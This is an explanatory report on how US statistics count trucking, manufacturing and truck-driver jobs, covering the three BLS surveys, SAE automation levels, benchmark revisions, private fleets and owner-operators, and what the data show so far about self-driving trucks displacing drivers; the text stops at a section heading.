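# Automation and jobs in US trucking and manufacturing: how many people work there, and what self-driving trucks have shown so far

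## Background: industries, occupations and driving automation

The best-known claim about automation and American freight is that self-driving trucks threaten the jobs of some 3.5 million truckers. Such warnings were common in the second half of the 2010s. In November 2016, a week after a truck running on software from Uber's startup Otto carried beer across Colorado, the Associated Press, in *Automated cars could threaten jobs of professional drivers* (2016), suggested that robots had taken millions of factory jobs and might take driving jobs next. The sociologist Steve Viscelli, in *Driverless*, noted dozens of reports and news articles that predicted something close to the end of the truck-driving profession. Viscelli projected that autonomous trucks could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers, less than a tenth of the 3.5 million.

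Estimates can differ that much because they depend on how many people count as truckers, what work they do, which machines would replace them, and when. Much of the gap comes from the count of truckers alone. According to Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*, the 3.5 million figure covers a group of driving occupations, in which only 1.7 million people drove tractor-trailers. The economists Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, also blamed inflated counts on a misreading of the federal occupational classification, and added that truckers do much besides driving. To follow disputes about these jobs, a reader needs to know how official statistics classify workers and what engineers mean when they call a truck automated.

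### Industry and occupation

US statistics classify workers by industry, based on what their workplace does, and by occupation, based on what they do there. An accountant at a trucking firm works in the truck transportation industry. A truck driver employed by a bakery company works in manufacturing, even if that driver does the same work as a driver at a freight carrier.

Truck transportation, code 484 in the North American Industry Classification System, consists of firms that haul other people's freight by road for pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation* divides the industry into general freight, which mostly travels on pallets in a container or van trailer, and specialized freight, which needs particular equipment because of its size, weight or shape. The industry had about 1.47 million payroll jobs in October 2026. Manufacturing, codes 31–33, had about 12.6 million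 in August. It covers every establishment that turns materials into new products by mechanical, physical or chemical means. Besides plants and mills, the Bureau's *Manufacturing* includes bakeries, candy stores and custom tailors that sell to the public what they make on the premises.

Occupations have a separate set of codes. The most relevant here is 53-3032, "heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers", or heavy-truck drivers for short. Most tractor-trailer drivers operate vehicles with a total weight above 26,000 pounds, including cargo. The code covers heavy-truck drivers in every industry. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, manufacturers provided about 7 percent of heavy-truck drivers' jobs in 2024. A private fleet is the group of trucks that a manufacturer, wholesaler or other non-trucking business runs to carry its own goods.

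"Jobs in truck transportation" and "truck drivers" are therefore overlapping groups, and neither contains the other. A rough estimate of how many people work in jobs open to automation would count the bakery's trucker twice if it added all manufacturing jobs to all heavy-truck drivers. Statisticians also assign an industry to each establishment, usually a single site, based on its principal activity, rather than to the company as a whole. If the bakery company ran its trucks from a separate depot, the drivers there could be counted in truck transportation, even though their employer and work had not changed.

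### The three surveys

Nearly every figure for these jobs comes from one of three surveys published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency for employment data. The BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note* sets out the rules for the monthly payroll and household surveys, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note* sets out those for the yearly occupation survey.

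| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | How often | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | About 119,000 businesses and government agencies, with some 622,000 worksites | Jobs, by industry | Monthly | Self-employed people without a corporation, farm workers, unpaid family workers, domestic staff, anyone on unpaid leave |
| Occupation survey (Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics) | About 1.1 million establishments, spread over three years | Employees, by occupation and industry | Yearly | The self-employed, unpaid family workers, domestic staff, most of agriculture |
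| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | About 60,000 households | People, each counted once | Monthly | Children under 16, the armed forces, people in institutions |

The payroll survey counts a driver who works for two carriers as two jobs, while the household survey counts one person. For trucking, the treatment of the self-employed matters more. Many truckers are owner-operators, who own their truck and work as independent contractors, and the two employer surveys miss them unless they have set up a corporation that pays them a salary. In the occupation survey, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking points out, private fleets have in recent years employed more heavy-truck drivers than for-hire trucking companies have, but for-hire trucking is ahead once the self-employed are included. The household survey includes owner-operators, but past research cited in the Bureau of Labor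 Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* found that it mistakenly counts some independent contractors as employees.

The payroll survey can also detect smaller changes than the household survey. For a monthly change in total employment to be statistically significant at the 90 percent level, it has to be about 136,000 in the payroll survey and about 600,000 in the household survey. Another advantage of the payroll survey is that the Bureau checks it once a year against near-complete records, the tax reports that almost all employers must file for unemployment insurance. The Bureau replaces its sample-based estimate for March with the count from those reports, then adjusts the surrounding months to fit. The difference between the two March figures, called the benchmark revision, has averaged 0.2 percent, up or down, for total nonfarm employment over ten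 years. It can be larger for a single industry, because estimates based on fewer workplaces have larger relative errors.

The occupation survey is the only one of the three that gives a detailed count of employees by occupation within each industry, but it picks up changes in that mix slowly. Its estimates for May 2025 pool answers from six rounds, the oldest from November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes the number of people at each workplace from recent tax records but models the mix of occupations partly on the older answers. If carriers began to replace drivers with technicians, a fall in their total number of employees would show up quickly, but the change in occupations would appear gradually over several years. None of these employment counts shows whether a machine took over a lost job, so that has to come from other evidence.

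### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Even a perfect count of drivers would give only the number of people who might be affected. Three steps separate a machine that can drive from a driver losing a job, and much of the confusion comes from treating estimates of what machines can do as forecasts of job losses.

Exposure is the extent to which a technology could do the tasks of a job, whether or not it ever does. Jobs usually involve many tasks. Heavy-truck drivers also secure cargo with ropes, chains and covers, inspect their trailers before and after a trip, keep a log of their hours and report mechanical trouble, and some load and unload. Software that drives flawlessly on a highway does none of these tasks. A job can therefore be highly exposed, because driving takes up most of its hours, and still include work that the employer needs a person to do.

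Adoption comes when firms use a technology in their ordinary business. This takes more than a working prototype: the machine has to cost less than the labor it saves, the law has to permit it, and customers and insurers have to accept it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018) recounts that a 2016 White House report on artificial intelligence and the economy put between 1.3 million and all 1.7 million heavy-truck jobs under threat. The White House report also said the change might take years or decades, because of "a further lag between technological possibility and widespread adoption." The range is thus an estimate of how many jobs are exposed to automation, with no date attached, and not a prediction of layoffs.

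Displacement means that a worker loses a job because a machine has taken over the work. This is narrower than a fall in the number of jobs, since an occupation can also shrink because workers retire and young people choose other trades. A 2017 forecast, summarized in the magazine Automotive Fleet, distinguished between the two. In one scenario, up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million professional trucking jobs in the United States and Europe would become redundant by 2030. Over two million drivers would be directly displaced, assuming that the prospect of driverless trucks had already discouraged newcomers.

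Adopting automation does not necessarily displace workers. A carrier may buy automated trucks to haul freight it lacks the drivers for, and a factory may install a welding robot and move its welder to inspection. Determining how common such cases are requires evidence, not just definitions.

### Levels of driving automation

Driving automation is usually described in terms set by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts automation into six levels, according to how the driver and the system divide the work of driving while the system is switched on. That work consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to events on it. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

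At Level 0, a person does the whole driving task. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. From Level 3 upward, the system does the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may still require a person to take over, so someone has to stay ready. A Level 4 system never needs a person to take over as long as it stays within set roads and conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

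The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for jobs. A Level 2 system keeps the truck in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but it cannot recognize some hazards, and the driver must watch the road throughout and step in immediately when needed. Such a system may make the work less tiring or safer, but it still requires a driver. At Level 4, nobody has to supervise, and the system must also handle its own failures. SAE International gives the example of a brake fault that pulls a vehicle to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the system off, while a Level 4 system detects and corrects the drift itself. It then keeps the impaired vehicle moving until it can reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop where a crash is less likely, such as on the shoulder of the road.

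A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which its designers assumed it would run. These may include the type of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the speed. One example in the standard is a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them to a distribution center 30 miles away, by one prescribed route and only in daylight. That truck needs no driver, but it cannot make any other trip, so it could replace only the people who drive that one.

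It is therefore hard to judge what work a machine can take on from its automation level without also knowing its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. Waymo's robotaxis also meet it, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them as the familiar example. The factory-built heavy trucks that the developer PlusAI plans to bring into commercial use in 2027, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, would meet it too. A Level 4 system may cover only part of a trip. If its domain ends at the highway exit, a person has to drive the truck to and from the highway, and the labor saved depends on whether that person must also ride along on the highway.

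The level also does not show whether the cab is empty. Manufacturers assign it themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could settle it conclusively. A truck designed for Level 4 is still labeled Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel, supervises every mile and intervenes when necessary. "Driverless" is a stricter term. It means that the truck runs on public roads with no person aboard who is responsible for driving it, though an observer may still ride in the cab as a passenger.

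People outside the truck may also take part in the trip. A remote assistant can look through the truck's cameras and tell the system that the object in its lane is only an empty bag, while the system keeps driving. If a person steers and brakes remotely, they are doing the driver's job from an office, and under the standard, this is not automation.

SAE International advises against using the term "self-driving". Some people use it only for vehicles with no driver present, while others use it for any system that performs part of the driving. The second meaning includes Level 2 trucks, which need as many drivers as ordinary trucks.

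## Sector employment: the payroll counts for trucking and manufacturing

In October 2026, truck transportation had 1,471,300 payroll jobs and manufacturing had 12,681,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Manufacturing had about 8.6 times as many jobs as trucking. Trucking accounted for 0.92 percent of the 159,293,000 nonfarm payroll jobs and manufacturing for 7.96 percent, or about one job in eleven combined. The October figures are preliminary because late answers from employers can still change them.

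| | Truck transportation | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, October 2026 | 1,471,300 | 12,681,000 |
| Share of all nonfarm payroll jobs | 0.92% | 7.96% |
| Change since October 2025 | −1,300 | +78,000 |
| Production or nonsupervisory employees, September 2026 | 1,303,300 | 8,754,000 |
| Their share of the sector's employees | 88% | 69% |
| Average workweek, September 2026 | 40.7 hours | 40.5 hours |
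| Private workplaces, first quarter of 2026 | 171,098 | 403,603 |

The average private-sector workweek is 34.4 hours, so jobs in both sectors are mostly full-time. Workplaces differ much more in size, averaging about 9 employees in trucking and 31 in manufacturing.

*November Jobs Report* (Smith, 2026) estimates that manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November, when total US payrolls fell by 6,000. Transportation and warehousing, the broad sector that includes trucking, lost 12,600. That loss is a poor guide to trucking employment, because trucking provides only 22 percent of the sector's jobs, and employment at the airlines, railroads, warehouses and parcel couriers in the sector often moves differently. In October, the sector gained 25,000 jobs while truck transportation gained none. Couriers and messengers accounted for 71,000 of the 104,000 jobs that the sector had added since February.

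### Production and nonsupervisory employees

The payroll survey also has a narrower category, "production and nonsupervisory employees", which is easy to mistake for a count of drivers and machine operators. In manufacturing, it includes production workers and people in related jobs, such as maintenance and storage. In trucking and other services, it includes everyone who does not supervise other people.

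Trucking had 1,303,300 nonsupervisory employees in September. That figure is not seasonally adjusted, so the 88 percent in the table is its share of the unadjusted total of 1,487,000. In its 2025 occupation survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found about 900,000 heavy-truck drivers in the industry, along with 98,480 people who move freight by hand, 56,870 mechanics and 44,960 light-truck drivers. Counting all 1.3 million nonsupervisory employees as heavy-truck drivers would overstate the number of those drivers by about 400,000.

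The category covered 8,757,000 people in manufacturing in October. Team assemblers are the largest production occupation that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for the sector, with 1,074,240 employees in 2025. Another 382,920 people inspected, tested, sorted or weighed products, and 241,490 were machinists. Some of these people run machines all day, while others mostly use their hands and eyes.

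The other 3.9 million manufacturing employees include managers, engineers and 112,200 purchasing agents. Automation could affect these jobs too, since software can do parts of a purchasing agent's work just as a robot can do parts of an assembler's. The category therefore does not separate jobs that machines might do from jobs they cannot.

### Freight and factory industries

The monthly employment release has a single line for truck transportation, with no separate figures for general and specialized freight or for long-distance and local hauling. This limits its use for studying driverless trucks, because their developers mainly want to automate long highway trips. If long-distance carriers cut drivers while local carriers hired them, the total could stay level.

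For manufacturing, the release has far more detail. Six industries provide 63 percent of the sector's jobs.

| Manufacturing industry | Employees, October 2026 | Change since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1,771,000 | −14,000 |
| Transportation equipment | 1,769,500 | +38,500 |
| Fabricated metal products | 1,468,600 | +29,900 |
| Machinery | 1,104,000 | +19,400 |
| Computers and electronics | 1,008,300 | +17,600 |
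| Chemicals | 906,900 | +3,300 |

The fabricated metal products industry, whose products range from hand tools to structural steel, employs almost exactly as many people as all of truck transportation. The food and transportation equipment industries each employ more. A single estimate of how automation will affect manufacturing jobs averages over workplaces as different as a meatpacking plant and a chip factory.

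The recent growth is also uneven. Makers of durable goods, such as machines and vehicles, added 123,000 jobs in the year to October, while makers of nondurable goods, such as food, paper and clothing, lost 45,000. In Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), Wolf Richter attributes the sector's return to growth to strong orders from the AI infrastructure boom, after decades in which automation and offshoring had cut its workforce. The gains in electronics, machinery and electrical equipment fit that explanation, but those in transportation equipment fit it less well. That industry added the most jobs, about three-quarters of them outside motor vehicles and parts, in a group that includes aircraft and ships.

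Between October 2025 and October 2026, total manufacturing employment rose by 78,000, but the number of production workers fell by 34,000, from 8,791,000 to 8,757,000. Employment among other staff therefore grew by 112,000. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, the economist Menzie Chinn (2026) also writes that even the official figures show very little recovery in blue-collar employment.

Factories had slightly fewer production workers in October 2026 than a year earlier, but their average workweek rose from 41.1 to 41.8 hours. Multiplying employees by hours gives about 1.3 percent more production labor than the year before, which suggests that robots were not replacing assemblers. Employers often lengthen the workweek when orders rise and they hesitate to hire.

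### Trucking since the 2022 peak

Truck transportation payrolls reached 1,588,600 in October 2022, the highest figure in Bureau of Transportation Statistics records, which begin in 1990. By March 2026 they had fallen to 1,464,100, a loss of 124,500 jobs, or 7.8 percent. The independent economist Aaron Terrazas said in FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs running at an 8-year low* that trucking payrolls had not been so low since late 2017, except during the worst of the pandemic.

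The slump began with a drop in freight, as the industry's output fell by 1.2 percent in 2022 and 4.4 percent in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Carriers had hired for a boom that was already ending, so they still used 1.8 percent more labor in 2022. They then cut it by 4.1 percent in 2023 and 3.0 percent in 2024.

From late 2025, however, trucking jobs kept falling while freight rates rose. David Spencer, an analyst at the freight broker Arrive Logistics, told FreightWaves that after several years of little or no increase in rates, many carriers could not yet afford to add drivers, or even keep the ones they had. He also pointed to new regulations and sharply rising fuel prices. Mazen Danaf, principal economist at Uber Freight, also said that tighter regulation was pushing drivers out of the market, and that diesel prices put particular financial strain on small carriers.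 A carrier pays for fuel at once but may wait 30 to 60 days for the customer's payment, and a small firm often lacks the cash to cover the gap.

None of the three analysts named automation as a cause in these comments, and prices also make it an unlikely one. If driverless trucks had replaced drivers on a large scale, they should have added capacity (the trucks and labor available to haul freight) and held rates down. Instead, Guthrie (2026) reported in *ACT* in October 2026 that capacity was tightening early ahead of the holiday season, amid regulatory pressure and rising costs. The Bureau's index of the prices that trucking firms receive rose about 10 percent, from 209.1 in July to 230.3 in October.

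Trucking payrolls have recovered slightly since the spring. The first estimate for May was 1,464,800, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The October figure was 7,200 above March but still 117,300 below the peak. Freight volumes remained uneven, with tonnage falling 1.8% in October after a strong gain in September (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA Truck Tonnage Index declined 1.8% in October*).

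### The benchmark revision

Much of trucking's decline appeared in the official figures only long after it happened. On January 9, 2026, FRED's *All Employees, Truck Transportation* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's economic database, listed the first published count for December 2025 as 1,513,300 employees. FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs flat in December, lowest since 2021* called that the lowest level in about four and a half years.

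A month later the Bureau carried out its yearly benchmark revision, and the December figure dropped to 1,466,900. Small later changes brought it to 1,467,200:

1,513,300 − 1,467,200 = 46,100 jobs, or 3.0 percent of the first estimate.

In percentage terms, trucking's revision was about fifteen times the average revision to total nonfarm employment, which is 0.2 percent. Measured from the current figure for the October 2022 peak, the loss was about 75,000 jobs using the first December count and about 121,000 using the revised one.

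The revision helped explain a rise in freight costs. In FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs*, Spencer noted that the cost of hauling a load had risen by roughly 25 percent, or about 40 cents a mile, since the end of November. A large, sudden drop in trucking employment would fit that increase, which was hard to explain if payrolls had barely changed.

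Small carriers may partly explain why the estimate ran too high. The Bureau cannot add new businesses to its sample immediately, so it uses a model fitted to past data to estimate how many jobs business openings and closings have added or removed. In a long slump, more carriers may close than past data would suggest, and the overestimate can then grow a little every month. FreightWaves found that the gap between the old and new figures did widen through 2025. Specialists sometimes expect such corrections. In December 2024, the freight analyst Avery Vise wrote in Heavy Duty Trucking that the revision due in February would probably show a smaller trucking workforce.

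The Bureau also issues a preliminary estimate of each revision, but only for broad sectors. The September 2025 estimate was for 6,600 more jobs in transportation and warehousing, which did not show that trucking's count would be cut. In the full revision, warehousing's December figure rose by 41,600, from 1,791,500 to 1,833,100, nearly offsetting the initial cut of 46,400 to trucking's count.

The Bureau reports 101,000 more manufacturing jobs in October 2026 than in December 2025, when the total was about 12,580,000. This gain has not yet been checked against tax records, which the Bureau has matched only through March 2025. A revision of 0.2 percent would change the sector's total by about 25,000 jobs and leave most of the gain in place, but one proportionally as large as trucking's would change it by more than 380,000 and could turn the gain into a large loss. Chinn notes that a separate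 series from the payroll processor ADP has been essentially flat, which raises questions about manufacturing's path over the past eight months.

Routine monthly revisions are much smaller. The first estimate of trucking jobs for August 2026 was 1,470,300, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, and by November revisions had lowered it by only 800. Revisions raised manufacturing's August figure by 11,000, to 12,649,000. An estimate that has barely changed for three months may therefore still be far from the count in the tax records.

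### How large an automation effect would show

If carriers replaced 5,000 drivers with driverless trucks over one year, an ordinary monthly swing in the payroll estimates could hide the entire loss. Those jobs would be 0.3 percent of trucking payrolls, lost at about 400 a month. The estimates that Vise (2025) reviewed in *Trucking Employment* had risen by 8,000 jobs in March 2025 and fallen by 4,400 in June.

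Even ten times as many replacements might not show up promptly in the payroll counts. The Bureau overestimated trucking employment for December 2025 by about 46,000 jobs, or 3 percent of the industry, so a loss of that size can be missing from the published figures for months. The benchmark eventually corrects the level, but the revision published in February 2026 used tax records for March 2025. The first revision to include job cuts made in April 2025 is due in early 2027, nearly two years after the cuts. The Bureau releases quarterly counts from the tax records sooner, and researchers can check the payroll estimates against those for an early warning.

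Even an accurate count of trucking jobs would not show why the number changed. The freight slump eliminated 124,500 trucking jobs in three and a half years, and analysts blamed the losses on rates, fuel and regulation. If driverless trucks replaced 20,000 drivers during another slump, those losses would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the decline. During a boom, hiring elsewhere could offset them completely. To isolate the effect of driverless trucks, researchers would need to compare employment records from the carriers and routes that use them with records from similar ones that do not.

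The same number of lost jobs would be even harder to detect in manufacturing, where 46,000 jobs are less than 0.4 percent of employment and fewer than the sector added over the past year. The total also combines much larger gains and losses. In the last quarter of 2025, shrinking and closing plants shed 395,000 jobs while growing and new plants added 399,000, a net gain of 4,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if new machines had caused a tenth of those losses, it would not be possible to tell from the net figure.

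### Owner-operators and private fleets

The count of 1,471,300 jobs in truck transportation also excludes owner-operators, except those who draw a salary from their own corporation. It usually falls by one when a carrier's employee buys a truck and hauls the same loads as a contractor, even though a person is still driving, and rises when an owner-operator takes a job with a carrier.

Such moves can make the payroll trend misleading in either direction. Terrazas told FreightWaves that the recent decline would look worse if the monthly figures included independent truckers, because years of low rates followed by the jump in diesel prices had "decimated" them as well. Independent truckers have less protection than large carriers when fuel costs rise.

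The Bureau also has a yearly series that counts the industry's unincorporated self-employed and unpaid family workers along with its employees. FRED publishes it as *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* (2026), with data from 1987 to 2025. The series is better suited than the payroll survey to comparing the industry's size over decades. Because it is annual and counts jobs rather than drivers, it is little use for detecting an early effect of driverless trucks.

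Private-fleet drivers are also missing from the truck transportation count, since the Bureau usually counts them in the industry of the company that owns the trucks. Business decisions unrelated to automation can therefore move drivers between sectors. If a food company closes its private fleet and hires a trucking firm, manufacturing loses jobs and truck transportation may gain about as many. If the company instead buys driverless trucks and dismisses its drivers, the job losses appear in manufacturing, where they could be mistaken for the effect of factory robots, and truck transportation employment does not change.

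## Occupation: who counts as a truck driver and where drivers work

More than half of the heavy-truck drivers on American payrolls work outside the trucking industry. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), employers had 2,062,040 heavy-truck drivers in May 2025. Firms in truck transportation employed 900,880 of them, which leaves:

2,062,040 − 900,880 = 1,161,160 drivers in other industries, or 56 percent.

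Trucking firms also employ about 570,000 people who do not drive heavy trucks, or 39 percent of their workforce. This is the industry's 1,471,300 payroll jobs in October 2026 minus its 900,880 heavy-truck drivers in May 2025. The 17-month gap makes little difference, since the share would be 38 percent even at the payroll low of March 2026. In the occupation survey for May 2023, which gives both numbers for the same date, the share was 42 percent.

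The table below combines the two classifications. Its driver counts are from May 2025, and its sector totals are from October 2026. The number of drivers in manufacturing is an estimate, derived below.

| | Truck transportation | Manufacturing | All other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 900,880 | about 156,000 | about 1,005,000 | 2,062,040 |
| Other employees | about 570,000 | about 12.5 million | about 140.3 million | about 153.4 million |
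| Drivers' share of employees | 61% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Few of the trucking industry's other employees drive light trucks. The industry employs less than 5 percent of the country's 983,300 light-truck drivers. Many more of its employees work in offices. In May 2023 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 178,640 office and administrative workers at trucking firms, including 38,150 dispatchers, who assign loads and routes to drivers. The industry also had 64,450 managers, 5,020 accountants and auditors, and 640 software developers.

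### Where the other drivers work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 2,235,100 heavy-truck driver jobs in 2024, including self-employed drivers. It breaks down that total by percentage, so job counts calculated from those percentages are approximate.

| Where heavy-truck drivers worked, 2024 | Share | Approximate jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Truck transportation | 40% | 894,000 |
| Wholesale trade | 12% | 268,000 |
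| Manufacturing | 7% | 156,000 |
| Self-employed | 7% | 156,000 |
| Construction | 6% | 134,000 |
| Everywhere else | 28% | 626,000 |

The last row combines several industries. In May 2023, courier and express delivery companies had 88,620 heavy-truck drivers, and warehousing and storage firms had 83,770, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. Another 50,760 worked in support activities for road transportation, which include towing, and 48,080 worked in waste collection. The film and video industry employed 1,380 and paid them the most, an average of $41.90 an hour, compared with $26.92 for the whole occupation.

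Because the Bureau rounds its percentages, manufacturing's 7 percent could mean anything from about 145,000 to 168,000 drivers. Adding the two sectors' payrolls to the national number of heavy-truck drivers would give:

1,471,300 + 12,681,000 + 2,062,040 = about 16.2 million.

That sum counts 900,880 drivers in trucking and about 156,000 in manufacturing twice. Without the duplicates, the total is about 15.2 million.

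About half of manufacturers' drivers seem to work for makers of nonmetallic mineral products, such as concrete, glass and bricks. These manufacturers had 77,500 heavy-truck drivers in May 2023, nearly a fifth of their workforce. Concrete has to reach the building site before it sets, so the plants that mix it need trucks and drivers nearby. The drivers' routes are short and often end on unpaved ground. Much of the driving in manufacturing is therefore very different from hauling packaged goods long distances.

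### The growth of private fleets

In 2012, the truck transportation industry still employed about half of all heavy-truck drivers on payrolls. *Private Fleets Continue to Outpace Trucking in Driver Employment* (Vise, 2025) found that private fleets caught up with the industry in 2021. By 2024, private fleets employed over 65,000 more heavy-truck drivers than the industry did.

The size of the lead depends on which fleets count as private. Vise includes only companies that move their own products and are not in the transportation business, which leaves out parcel carriers and commercial warehouses. If private fleets included every employer except trucking firms and governments, they would have moved ahead as early as 2018, and their lead would now exceed 250,000. But that definition would include UPS and Federal Express, whose business is carrying other people's parcels. Amazon is harder to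 classify because it both sells goods and delivers them.

Vise suggests that companies wanted more control over their distribution after the freight market swung wildly in 2017–2018 and 2020–2021. When demand surges, a manufacturer that relies on outside carriers may have to pay much more or wait for a truck. Having its own trucks and drivers gives it some protection, but it also has to pay for them when business is slow. Over the past decade, heavy-truck employment fell sharply in mining but grew faster in every other major private-fleet category than in truck transportation.

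Online shopping has further reduced the truck transportation industry's share of heavy-truck drivers. Couriers and messengers, which are outside that industry, employed fewer than 30,000 of these drivers in 2014 and nearly 110,000 in 2024. Vise does not count these businesses as private fleets.

The shift continued during the freight slump. Between the May 2023 and May 2025 surveys, the number of heavy-truck drivers at trucking firms fell by 16,130, from 917,010 to 900,880. The number in all other industries rose by 33,770, to 1,161,160, so the national total grew by 17,640, or 0.9 percent. This rise could be sampling error, since the 2023 total alone had a standard error of about 14,000. Even so, the national figures do not show the occupation shrinking along with the trucking industry's payrolls.

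A driver in a private fleet may also do different work from one at a for-hire carrier. *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (Burks and Monaco, 2018) cites an analysis of past federal surveys of truck users, the last from 2002. It found that private fleets produced about as much trucking as for-hire carriers, but tended to use more and smaller trucks that each covered fewer miles. If that pattern still holds, the growth of private fleets has added many drivers whose trips are poorly suited to self-driving trucks built for long highway runs. But the surveys predate most of that growth, so they are too old to settle the question.

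### Where the 3.5 million comes from

The commonly cited figure of 3.5 million truckers matches the household survey's category "driver/sales workers and truck drivers", which combines three occupations that the occupation survey lists separately.

| Occupation | Code | Employees, 2017 | Employees, May 2025 | Average yearly pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 53-3032 | about 1,750,000 | 2,062,040 | $59,710 |
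| Light truck drivers | 53-3033 | 877,670 | 983,300 | $48,770 |
| Driver/sales workers | 53-3031 | about 427,000 | 409,180 | $40,730 |
| All three | 53-3030 | about 3,055,000 | 3,454,520 | $54,350 |

Driving a heavy truck requires a commercial driver's license. Light-truck drivers use smaller vehicles, mostly to pick up and drop off packages and small shipments within a city or region. Driver/sales workers also make local deliveries, but selling is part of the job. For example, a driver might bring bread to the same shops each morning and take their orders.

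The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation and age* gives the newest household-survey figure for the combined category, 3,583,000 people in 2025. This is an 11-month average because the federal shutdown prevented the October survey, so it is not strictly comparable with other years. Data USA's *Driver/sales workers & truck drivers* page lists 3,501,708 people in the same category in 2023.

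Heavy-truck drivers make up 60 percent of the employees in the table's three occupations. If the same share applies to the household survey's 3,583,000 people, about 2.1 million of them drive heavy trucks and more than 1.4 million do not.

Official publications have helped blur the difference between tractor-trailer drivers and delivery drivers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *America Keeps on Truckin'* reported that "more than 3.5 million people work as truck drivers". The next sentence explained that they drove "large tractor-trailers or delivery trucks", but a reader who took only the number would have missed this.

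Counting commercial license holders would also give a misleading number of truck drivers. Burks and Monaco report a federal estimate that about 4 million people used a commercial driver's license at work in 2017, 3.1 million of them in interstate transportation. Employers had only about 1.75 million heavy-truck drivers that year. Many of the other license holders drove buses, and some worked on farms, which the occupation survey mostly omits. Some states also require more people to hold a commercial license. California, for example, requires one for anyone whose main occupation is driving, whatever the size of the vehicle.

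### Parcel vans, cement mixers and leased trucks

Whether a count of truckers includes a driver can depend on the driver's employer, vehicle or contract. The table shows how the definitions apply to seven kinds of worker.

| Worker | In truck transportation's 1.47 million payroll jobs? | Among the 2.06 million heavy-truck drivers? | In the household survey's 3.58 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor-trailer driver on a carrier's payroll | Yes | Yes | Yes |
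| Dispatcher at the same carrier | Yes | No | No |
| Parcel driver in a delivery van | No | No | Yes |
| Tractor-trailer driver at a parcel company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cement-mixer driver at a concrete plant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unincorporated owner-operator leased to a carrier | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse collector on a garbage truck | No | No | No |

Parcel companies belong to the couriers and messengers industry, so their drivers do not count toward employment in truck transportation. Those who deliver packages to the door in vans are light-truck drivers, while those who pull trailers between sorting centers, often overnight and on highways, are heavy-truck drivers. The trailer drivers' work closely resembles what developers of driverless trucks want to automate, but losing those jobs would not reduce employment in truck transportation.

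The occupation code for heavy-truck drivers covers long-haul freight drivers as well as cement-mixer drivers, who have to position the truck at the building site, work the chute and watch how the concrete flows. It also covers tow-truck drivers, who spend much of their time attaching disabled vehicles. The national total of heavy-truck drivers doesn't separate these jobs. The code excludes refuse collectors, even those who drive heavy trucks, because they have their own occupation, which had 147,240 employees in May 2025.

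An owner-operator leased to a carrier hauls loads under the carrier's name and looks like one of its employees to other motorists and often to the customer. But the driver is missing from both employer surveys unless they draw a salary from their own corporation.

### How many drivers own their trucks

Estimates of the number of self-employed truckers differ by a factor of almost four. The lowest comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose 7 percent share works out at about 156,000 people in 2024. Burks and Monaco arrived at a similar number for 2016. They took an official estimate that included the self-employed and subtracted the occupation survey's count of employees:

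1,871,700 − 1,705,520 = 166,180 self-employed drivers, or 9 percent of the total.

Earlier research put owner-operators at 10 to 15 percent of heavy-truck drivers. Given 2,062,040 employees, those shares would imply about 229,000 to 364,000 owner-operators today.

The highest number is in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of Truckers at All-Time High* (2019), which counted 587,000 truck transportation businesses without employees and assumed that each was one person. Together with nearly 1.5 million employees, they brought the industry's workforce above 2 million. But the count of businesses can include people who aren't full-time truckers, such as someone who hauls a few loads a year alongside another job, or the owner of a small moving van. The number of full-time owner-operators is probably well below 587,000, though how far below is uncertain.

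Whether most heavy-truck drivers work outside the truck transportation industry depends on how many drivers are self-employed. More than half of drivers who are employees work outside it, but the split is close to even once owner-operators are included. If all self-employed drivers haul freight for hire, and so belong in the industry, its share of all heavy-truck drivers would be 48 percent with 156,000 self-employed drivers and 52 percent with 364,000.

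The household survey cannot settle the number either, even though it includes the self-employed. Its total for the three driving occupations is only about 128,000 higher than the occupation survey's, which is less than the lowest estimate of self-employed heavy-truck drivers alone. The gap also reflects other differences between the surveys, such as how they count people with two jobs.

### "The most common job in most states"

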